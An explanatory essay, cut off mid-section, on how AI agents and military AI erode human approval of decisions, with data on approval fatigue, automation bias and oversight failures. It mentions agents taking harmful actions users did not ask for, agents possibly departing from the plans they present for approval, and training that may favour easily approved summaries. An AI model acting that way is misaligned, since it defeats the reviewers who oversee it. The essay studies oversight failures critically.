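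Users were already avoiding the approval requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told the software to stop asking about a type of command. Gusto, a customer, adopted auto mode because its engineers were turning off the checks to avoid tiresome requests, so auto mode gave those engineers an automated check where they had none.

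There was also a commercial case for auto mode. Users on Team and Enterprise plans who adopted it ship about 25% more pull requests, which are packages of code changes submitted for review. Customers chose whether to adopt it, so keener or more experienced teams may account for part of the difference. If dropping approvals produced the whole gain, Amdahl's law implies that approvals had taken up a fifth of work time. A company that kept them would then need five developers to match a rival's four. That gain is far smaller than 21-fold, but it is large enough to matter to a manager with a budget.

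Anthropic also stopped charging these subscribers for the computing that the automated check uses. It advertised auto mode as a way to leave its newer models running for hours, and longer runs use more of what the company sells.

People are still involved, but they now approve the finished work instead of each action. At Adobe, agents build and check web pages in auto mode, and engineers receive the finished pull requests. At the self-driving company Nuro, agents work overnight and return finished changes by morning. A reviewer can still reject the result but can't undo what the agent did while producing it.

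### AI companies as early adopters

The shift has gone furthest in the companies that make the agents. Before Claude Code appeared in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code Anthropic added to its own software. By May 2026, Anthropic put the share at over 80%. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) reports that the company's prospectus for selling shares to the public puts it at over 90% for September, with each engineer contributing more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

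Code volume exaggerates the gain, because an agent can write long programs that do little. The prospectus also doesn't define a "contribution". Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, used an earlier figure of eight times as much code to estimate the effect on research. Assuming the code was of equal quality, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output in every economic model Kwa tried.

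Writing code is still mostly execution, and the more important change is in who directs the research. Anthropic grades its research and development work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, devised by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of this work in February 2026 and 26% in August, and it led or collaborated closely on more than 90%. It did none of the work with full autonomy.

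METR reached a similar conclusion in its own investigation at Anthropic. According to Globaia, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as in 2024 and most of 2025, and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up. The agents mainly helped researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on their own. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction.

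### Beyond software

Software engineering made up nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's February study, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Programmers can test an agent's work by running it, whereas checking a legal argument or a diagnosis may take as much expertise as producing one. Anthropic suggests that the difficulty of checking could slow adoption in law, medicine and finance.

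According to Semafor's *Anthropic report shows scale of AI threat to jobs* (2025), three-quarters of companies that work with Claude hand it whole tasks. These companies had already chosen to buy an advanced AI model, while many businesses use no AI at all, so the figure is weak evidence about a typical employer.

There are signs that the use of AI agents is spreading. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent on writing documents or analysing data roughly doubled, to 20%. Among users outside software jobs, those in management, sales and law increased fastest. Agents are also starting to act for consumers. *The Coasean Singularity*, an economic analysis by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, notes that they already shop, negotiate and search for products, though imperfectly.

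### Competition or convenience?

One way to tell the two motives apart is to ask whether people would still hand over the decision if nobody else did. A programmer who is tired of clicking "approve" would. Shahidi and colleagues point out that people will use an agent even if its decisions are of similar or lower quality, as long as it saves them enough effort. Most of the data on individual users fits this explanation. Competition isn't needed to explain why users approve more actions automatically as they gain experience, or why a consumer wants someone else to compare the prices of gas grills.

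People who use agents for convenience can put pressure on others to do the same. Suppose a few job applicants have agents send out hundreds of applications each. Employers then receive so many that an applicant who writes each letter by hand is less likely to be noticed, so more applicants turn to agents. Shahidi and colleagues warn that adopting agents can be rational for each person or company and still leave everyone with a poor outcome.

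The 25% gain in pull requests lies somewhere between the two. It shows that dropping approvals may give a company an advantage, but Gusto said it dropped them because of fatigue. The usage data contain no case of a company giving up human control because a rival had done so, which would be evidence of competition. Competition is easier to see among the companies that sell agents. When Anthropic announced auto mode, it compared the feature's resistance to attacks with that of a similar feature in OpenAI's Codex, so the two companies are at least competing to sell agents that need less supervision.

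The clearest evidence is in Anthropic's prospectus. As quoted in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the company expects its internal use of Claude to keep "further strengthening our leadership position". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets the filing as saying that the core business plan is for each model to help build the next, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if this fails. Anthropic has reason to make the plan sound both necessary and promising, because a prospectus is meant to attract investors. But a company that tells investors it must automate its research to keep up will find it hard to slow down if its rivals don't.

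An agreement would affect the two motives differently. If Anthropic and OpenAI automate research mainly because they fear each other, a rule binding both could let them hold back. But a programmer with hundreds of commands to approve would find the job just as tedious if every competitor had to do it too.

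## Does a person who approves the machine's choice still decide?

Even if a treaty required the programmer with hundreds of commands to approve each one, the AI could still be making every decision. An advisory rule protects human control only if the person judges the advice before accepting it. Psychologists use the term *automation bias* for people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

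### The 1,053 testers

Before Anthropic made automatic approval the default in Claude Code, it measured how well people review permission requests. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

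The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while the automated check blocked 937, or 89%. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The automated check did equally well throughout.

Requiring a person's approval as well as the automated check's would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The automated check let 116 dangerous commands through, and people caught six of those.

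Anthropic was defending a change to its own product, and the set-up may have made people look worse than they are. The testers weren't working on their own code, so a disaster would not have harmed them, but people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The announcement also omits how many harmless commands the check would have blocked, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

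Anthropic found a similar but weaker pattern in real use. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic approval. Users chose their own approval mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

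### Single actions and whole plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to carry out a single action. When Claude presents a plan for approval, they reject 39%.

The contrast suggests that people exercise more judgement over plans than over single actions, although even a careful reviewer would approve most single actions because most are harmless. A programmer usually knows what a new feature should do, and can see when a plan would build the wrong one. To judge a command to delete a folder, the programmer has to know what else depends on that folder, and may already have answered dozens of similar requests that day.

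However, many of the 39% may have rejected a plan because they wanted something different, not because they spotted a danger in it. Approving a plan also controls the agent only if the agent follows it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites evidence that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as an accurate account of what it will do. Unless other software holds the agent to the plan, the agent may do something the developer didn't approve.

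### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), long before coding agents existed. The paper discusses industrial plants where computers had taken over control and the former operators watched the computers.

A company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working properly, which Bainbridge called an "impossible task". The computer weighs more factors, and does so faster, so the operator can't follow its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if the company bought the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, the operator has no good standard for accepting or rejecting its decisions.

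Even a highly motivated person can't pay attention to a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Companies sometimes made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but, as Bainbridge observed, "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". People can also sign off on a machine's choice without noticing what it is.

The operator also gets worse at the job, because skills fade without use. Yet an operator has to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when the job needs more skill than usual. People who ran a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone responding to an alarm has no such preparation. The first people to monitor automated plants had previously run them by hand, and Bainbridge worried that their successors would never have learned how.

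Mitchell and colleagues, two of whom work at the AI company Hugging Face, apply these ironies to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user wants the job finished but is also responsible for stopping the agent if necessary. The agent produces reasoning, plans and actions faster than the user can read them. Its constant requests cause *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. People who see the AI's answer before forming a view also tend to settle near it, an effect called *anchoring*.

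Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Companies use people's approvals as a sign of success when training and evaluating agents. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident, simple summaries that are easy to approve, which will make the next reviewers less careful. This is a prediction, and they don't report measuring the effect.

Some direct evidence of lost skill comes from Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied 1,443 patients given colonoscopies without AI in the three months before and the three months after their clinics introduced it. Medical Brief reports that the share of these colonoscopies in which doctors found a tumour fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. As Scimex notes, the study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill, and the doctors may simply have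 become less watchful.

### Doctors with a wrong adviser

Researchers can measure automation bias in medicine by planting errors in an AI's advice and counting how many doctors follow them. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the rating was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

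Training doesn't remove the problem either. In a 2025 randomised trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases after a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). They could consult ChatGPT's advice, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors who got advice with serious errors in three of the six cases scored 14 percentage points lower than those who got advice without those errors.

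Both experiments used an adviser that was wrong far more often than a good one would be. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 cases, and pathologists became less accurate in only 0.6% of observations after seeing its advice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with real patients in which doctors who had an AI's assessment wrote notes that looked no different from those of doctors who didn't.

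This is reassuring for patients, but less so for treaty design, because a treaty would keep the person involved for the rare case in which the AI is badly wrong. A person may also read the advice carefully and still be misled. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 doctors answer questions about skin disease, first alone and then with an AI's answer and its sources. With the AI's help, the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, raising their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

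Chanda and colleagues then looked at cases in which the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong. When none of the sources seemed to support the AI, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one seemed to, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, but these doctors were looking at the evidence, as a good reviewer should, and the problem was that the AI had chosen that evidence.

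### When the AI is better than its reviewer

A person who weighs the advice may still make a worse decision than the AI would have made alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. It measured differences in Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the person or the AI alone.

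According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a person and an AI working together gained 0.46 over the person alone when the person was the stronger of the two, and lost 0.54 against the AI alone when the AI was stronger. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. The people were poor at telling when to trust the AI.

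Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. Across 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 worse than the better of the two working alone. Combinations did better when people and AI took different parts of a task, but those studies may differ in other ways too, so the researchers treat this as a lead for further experiments.

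Averages can hide very different ways of using an adviser. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) had people estimate the probability of real events, some with an AI model and some without. The error score is the average squared error multiplied by 100, so lower is better, and answering "50%" every time would score 25.

| Forecaster | People | Error score |
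|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly copied the AI | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI models alone (average of four) | – | 5.5 |

Ming equates the third group with the classic human in the loop. Its members did worse than people with no AI, apparently because they used the model to confirm their guesses rather than to challenge them. The fourth group did better than any of the models. This was a pilot study with nine people in each of those groups, and Ming sorted them afterwards by how they had worked, so it can't show that the fourth group's method would help everyone.

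If AI keeps getting better, fewer people will be able to improve on its answers, and the argument that human review makes decisions more accurate will weaken. That argument already fails in some jobs. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, points out that the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because correcting the computer makes a crash more likely.

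The case for an advisory treaty therefore has to rest on something other than average accuracy. Most of these experiments use questions with a known right answer and an AI that is trying to find it. A treaty is meant to guard against an AI that might recommend a plan that serves the wrong goal, or one that is disastrous in a way the AI's accuracy record gave no reason to expect. A reviewer who makes everyday decisions slightly worse could be worth having if they would stop such a plan. But they would have to notice the problem, and staying alert gets harder the more often the AI has been right.

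### Green's argument that oversight can make things worse

A rule requiring human review may do harm, as well as waste money, if the reviewer can't do the job. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies from around the world and found that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies call for. Green also found that, because the policies assume people can, an agency may adopt a system that it would otherwise have had to defend on its merits.

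The person who approves the machine's choice may then take the blame. Detroit police arrested a man because of a false match from a facial recognition system, and the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the people who chose to use it were more responsible than those who failed to catch its mistake.

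Courts have also relied on human discretion. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consider a computer-generated score of a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as the judge made the final decision. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have given the same sentence without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any decision, and that if it is allowed to, it needs a better safeguard than the judge's freedom to ignore it.

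Some official guidance treats constant agreement with the machine as a warning sign of rubber-stamping, but refusals can also be bad decisions. American judges have often overridden a computer's recommendation to release a defendant, which put more people in jail before trial. If a treaty set a quota for refusals, reviewers could meet it without thinking any harder than before.

Green opposes letting algorithms decide without people. He proposes that before an agency adopts a system, it should have to show that the system suits the decision and that people can oversee it. The agency would test this in experiments, first with ordinary volunteers and then with the staff who would do the job. The public or an elected body would have to approve the system, and monitoring would continue after adoption. A treaty on these lines would put the burden of proof on the state that wanted to use the AI.

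### Can better review restore judgement?

Many reviewers in these studies had a poorly designed job. They saw the machine's answer first, had little to go on, and gained nothing by refusing. Mitchell and colleagues collect measures that could improve matters:

- The reviewer records a decision before seeing the AI's.
- The software groups related actions for review together, and automated checks handle whatever needs no judgement.
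- The employer plants known errors in the AI's output, and gives reviewers who miss them a break, other work or more training.
- Reviewers take regular breaks, rotate between tasks and practise the work without AI.
- Nobody reviews output whose approval would benefit them, and reviewers have no targets that reward speed.

There is evidence for some of these ideas. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors diagnosed six cases, again with serious errors in half of the AI's advice. Some of the doctors also saw the AI's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each answer, which was itself based on the verdicts of three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others.

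*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to keep the person's view independent. A person and an AI each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, the decision stands. If they disagree, a second person chooses. On data from medical diagnosis, forecasting and other fields, this method was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28–44% less human work.

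Suppose a person and an AI each make a choice, and a second person settles any disagreement. Each person is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The first person and the AI are then both right in 72% of cases and disagree in 26%. The second person settles four-fifths of the disagreements correctly, which brings the total to 92.8%, better than the AI alone. But if the AI is right 99% of the time, the same procedure is right only 95.7% of the time, because in most cases where the second person overrules the AI, the AI was right. The advantage also shrinks if the people and the AI tend to make the same mistakes.

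Reviewing independently also takes longer. In the 60-minute job described earlier, checking the AI's answer took 10 minutes. A reviewer who had to reach an answer alone first might need most of the original hour, and the company would lose nearly all the time it had saved. The procedure is also better suited to questions with a few possible answers, such as whether a mole is cancerous. Two people asked to design a research programme would rarely produce the same one, so disagreement with the AI's version would mean little.

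Customers may not ask for more demanding review either. Ming also tested a model that asked questions instead of giving answers, and users rated it about 1 or 2 out of 10. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs or lead them to hand over personal decisions. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations showed severe signs. But in feedback data, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe signs. A company that makes its model more demanding for users' own good risks losing them to a competitor.

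Some people expect users to learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission in the middle of a long series of actions that the person must keep in mind. They add that AI may be improving too fast for people to catch up.

### What a treaty would have to require

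If negotiators want people to decide, they will have to regulate how people review the AI's choices as well as require their approval. They would first have to choose which decisions need careful review, because nobody can give full attention to everything. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) recommends the tightest control over tasks that are hard to undo, and closer oversight where results are hard to check. Together with the figures from Claude Code, this suggests requiring people to approve whole plans and irreversible steps, and using technical limits to keep the AI within what they approved.

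The reviewer would also need information from outside the AI, the authority to refuse, and protection from punishment for refusing. For the gravest decisions, the treaty could require a person to write down their own judgement before anyone sees the machine's recommendation. Staff would have to keep practising the work themselves, or in ten years there might be nobody able to write that judgement.

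Planted errors could test whether all this works. If reviewers had to catch at least 18 of 20, someone who catches half of such errors would pass about once in 5,000 attempts. Anthropic's testers, with a catch rate of 13.6%, would have no realistic chance of passing. But people have to invent the errors, and a very capable AI might make mistakes that neither they nor the reviewers would recognise.

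Finally, the treaty would have to limit the workload. Tomašev and colleagues argue that employers need to establish how many agents one expert can oversee without getting too tired or making too many errors. Bainbridge had already concluded that if a person must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a rate that the person can follow, even if that is technically less efficient. The 1,000 agents in the earlier example kept 500 reviewers busy at one minute per action. If each review had to take at least five minutes, they would need 2,500 reviewers.

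## How does military competition push people out of targeting decisions?

Spending five minutes on every review would lose a company money, but the same delay could kill the whole crew of a warship under missile attack. Soldiers call the steps from detecting a target to striking it the *kill chain*. A sensor detects something, someone identifies it, a commander decides whether to attack, and a weapon strikes the target. Armed forces try to finish these steps before the enemy can move, hide or fire first. As machines speed up the other steps, the human decision takes up a larger share of the total time.

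### Too little time

Suppose a ship's radar first detects a low-flying missile 25 km away, and the ship must destroy it at least 5 km out. At 300 metres a second, slightly slower than sound, the missile takes 67 seconds to cover the 20 km between those points. If the radar needs 10 seconds to establish a track and the interceptor needs 8 seconds to reach the missile, the crew have 49 seconds to decide. They would have only 4 seconds if the missile were supersonic and flew at 900 metres a second.

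Many slow targets cause the same problem. If defenders spot 50 drones 4 km away, approaching together at 40 metres a second, the drones will arrive in 100 seconds. One operator approving every shot would have two seconds per drone. Ten operators would have 20 seconds per drone, but an attacker can usually buy drones faster than a defender can train operators.

Air defence systems therefore often have an automatic mode, which puts the crew on the loop. A commander still decides whether and where to switch it on and what kinds of object it may shoot at, but does so before the attack, without having seen the object the system will fire at.

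During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a crew fired at a British Tornado jet that the battery's computer had classified as an incoming missile, and killed both airmen. On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after mistaking it for a ballistic missile, and killed the pilot. The soldiers who shot down the Tornado made the decision to fire, but they had little time and little information beyond the computer's classification.

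Such mistakes are hard to avoid when nearly everything in the sky is friendly. Suppose a system detects every enemy missile but mistakes one friendly aircraft in 2,000 for a missile, and 20,000 friendly flights pass for every ten missiles. It will raise ten true alarms and ten false ones. A crew that trusts every alarm because the system is 99.95% accurate on friendly aircraft will be firing at a friendly aircraft half the time.

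### No radio link

In Ukraine, an unreliable radio link is often the obstacle to having a human decide on a strike. *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, attributes about 70% of Russian casualties to drones. Many of these drones have a pilot who steers by live video, and the other side tries to jam the signal. If a drone needs a human's permission to strike, it can't attack when jamming blocks that permission.

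One way to keep a drone on target after it loses its signal is *autonomous terminal guidance*. The pilot marks a target while the link still works, and software on the drone then tracks it and steers towards it. The pilot chooses the target but doesn't control the last part of the flight, so nobody can call off the strike if a civilian car pulls up beside the target. The US military classes this kind of weapon as semi-autonomous because a person selected the target.

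The next step would be to let the drone find its own target, but Ukrainian developers had practical reasons to hesitate. In the Air Force Times copy of *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), published in March, a developer named Matviyuk said that automatic targeting captured "less than half of the targets" because the enemy camouflaged them. The Ukrainian companies interviewed left the final strike to a person. By September, both armies were relying more and more on autonomous targeting, according to the Ukrainian news site Glavcom.

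An army can sometimes get around jamming without making its drones autonomous. Both armies also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the video and commands without radio. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag, but it keeps the pilot in control until impact.

### Maven and the thousand targets

Most of the targets in the 2026 war with Iran were not missiles in flight. When the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February, they struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. The total reached 13,000 by the end of the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

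US forces planned these strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that brings satellite images, radar and intelligence reports together on one screen. Maven can suggest targets, help rank them, and calculate the fuel and munitions for each strike (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). Language models such as Anthropic's Claude summarise documents for it. Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander in the region, said AI can turn work that took hours or days "into seconds" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

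Maven is an adviser in the sense used here, because US policy still requires people to select all targets, according to Defense One (2026). People could have had more than the 86-second average to check each target, because many can work at once and they can check fixed targets long before the war starts. Spending five person-hours on each of 1,000 targets would occupy 625 people for one eight-hour shift, which is a lot of work but possible for a force that employs thousands of intelligence staff.

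So the time limit on these decisions came mainly from the plan of attack, which was to strike so much so quickly that Iran would have no time to respond. This is also competitive pressure, but a commander can relax it by accepting a slower campaign, which isn't an option for a ship's crew with 4 seconds left.

### The school at Minab

On the first day, US forces struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab, killing 156 people, 120 of them children. The United States at first denied responsibility. According to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), NPR later confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found US forces responsible. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

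The building had once belonged to the Iranian military base next door. According to Defense One, the inquiry found that a fence had separated it from the base since sometime between 2013 and 2016, so the American record of the site was about ten years out of date.

Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame people. Analysts had missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, as well as public information about the school, which was even in Iranian business listings. An AI system that compared old and new images, or simply searched the internet, might have caught the mistake. Lawfare also blames the Pentagon's practices, noting that a US strike in Afghanistan in August 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after an ordinary human misidentification.

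Other accounts give AI a larger role. O'Connor cites press reports in which US officials blamed old intelligence, warnings that were ignored, and too much reliance on AI. Defense One concludes that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can check the steps. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that a note identifying the site as a school was missed during targeting. It adds that the US military has an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, but it's unclear whether anyone used it here.

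These explanations are compatible. People created the error and left it in the records, and a fast campaign gave them fewer chances to notice it before a strike. But a slower campaign might not have saved the school, since American analysts had already had a decade without time pressure to correct the record and had failed to do so. The strongest argument against the way the Pentagon used AI is that it sped up the planning of strikes without speeding up the checks to match. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI features that prevent such harm, so they don't get them.

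David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, believes that a person decided on the strike with AI's help, according to NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'*. If so, a treaty that only required AI to stay advisory would have allowed it. People can lose much of their control over targeting even when a person approves every step. Automation bias creates the same problem in offices and hospitals.

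The campaign also raises doubts about the value of speed. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking US forces in November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the pace and scale of strikes with military success. If he is right, armies may give up human judgement for a smaller advantage than they expect.

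### The April 2026 doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine, the official guidance on how US forces decide what to fire at, but did not announce it. Bloomberg reviewed the document and reported on it in June, in an article carried by NDTV. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning a person initiates each action. A new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the person "on the loop".

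The chapter also suggests that US forces may have to remove the person altogether and "adopt completely autonomous systems" because of the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI. Anthropic's data on coding agents contained no case of a company giving up human control because a rival had done so, but here the armed forces of the leading AI power cite their rivals' progress as a reason they may have to give it up.

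The passage is a forecast, though, and doesn't authorise any weapon. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and holds commanders responsible whatever tools they use. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. Asked about the document, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This doesn't contradict the forecast, because the official was describing current practice. The statement doesn't specify which decisions count as critical.

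### Directive 3000.09

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. Its January 2023 version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designers to build weapons with autonomous functions so that people can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports a Pentagon official's view that the directive keeps a human operator in the loop, but the text requires less than that.

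The word "appropriate" leaves the level of judgement open, and judgement can mean deciding when and where to use a weapon that then picks its own targets. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. It doesn't ban such weapons, but senior officials must approve most of them before development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review if there is an urgent military need.

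The directive also covers only weapons. Maven doesn't launch any, so software that proposes a thousand targets can fall outside rules that apply to a drone that attacks one. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that an AI-run kill chain should itself count as a weapon system. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) points to weapons that could already run fully autonomously but that US forces use as semi-autonomous only because policy requires it. Yue's email agent was likewise limited by an instruction, not by its capabilities.

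President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and required a review every year after that. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that a rushed revision could endanger US and allied troops, including through friendly fire. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

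Outsiders have trouble judging how the rules work in practice. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the department rarely discloses which weapons go through the directive's review. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a rare exception in October, when Congress's audit office surveyed officials on ten of the more than 300 AI projects under way. Four of the ten said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. The office that helps teach those principles had filled three of its ten posts.

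### A command for autonomous warfare

Hegseth has announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, to be led by a four-star officer. He told troops on 30 September that war was speeding up faster than "the process to support it" (The Straits Times). Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants to propose a commander to the president by 7 January 2027 and have the command working by 1 October.

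The president can create the command, but some of the buying and budget powers that Hegseth described may need a new law, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes weak support in Congress.

The name also suggests more autonomy than the plan necessarily contains. The command's approved mission is to build large numbers of cheap unmanned systems, and a soldier can pilot an unmanned drone for its entire flight. But large numbers create pressure to automate. A force with 10,000 drones in the air would need 10,000 pilots if each drone had one, and building cheap drones makes little sense if each always needs a pilot who is expensive to employ. The Army has told its staff to speed up work on "autonomous fires", meaning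 artillery and missiles, for the 2028 financial year.

### What the rivals are doing

The argument from competition depends on what China and Russia do, or what the United States expects them to do. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports the view that the United States may have to develop autonomous weapons if its competitors choose to. Trump's memorandum asserts that competitors already use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but offers no evidence.

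Russia's growing use of autonomous targeting in Ukraine is some evidence that it is removing people from targeting decisions. Russian diplomats also joined American diplomats in September to remove a draft UN text's requirement that people verify AI-selected targets, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which cites the Washington Post.

The evidence on China is more about investment than known practice. *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, from the Canadian disarmament group Project Ploughshares, describes heavy Chinese and American spending on military AI, with little trust between the two countries and no binding agreement on its use. Security experts in both countries have called for limits. None of this shows that China has removed people from its strike decisions. Britain's position is less clear. UNN reported in September that British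 companies would use battlefield data from Ukraine to develop AI-powered drones, but this does not establish who would approve the drones' strikes.

Fear of a rival's weapons can lead a military to take people out of targeting decisions, even without proof that the rival has those weapons. An American planner has to prepare for the weapons China may have in five years, and a Chinese planner who reads about the April doctrine has a reason to prepare for American ones. Each side then treats the other's preparations as evidence of a threat.

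### Can one supplier hold out?

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* recounts. Anthropic, whose models the military used on classified networks, refused to allow two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology wasn't yet reliable enough for such weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force.

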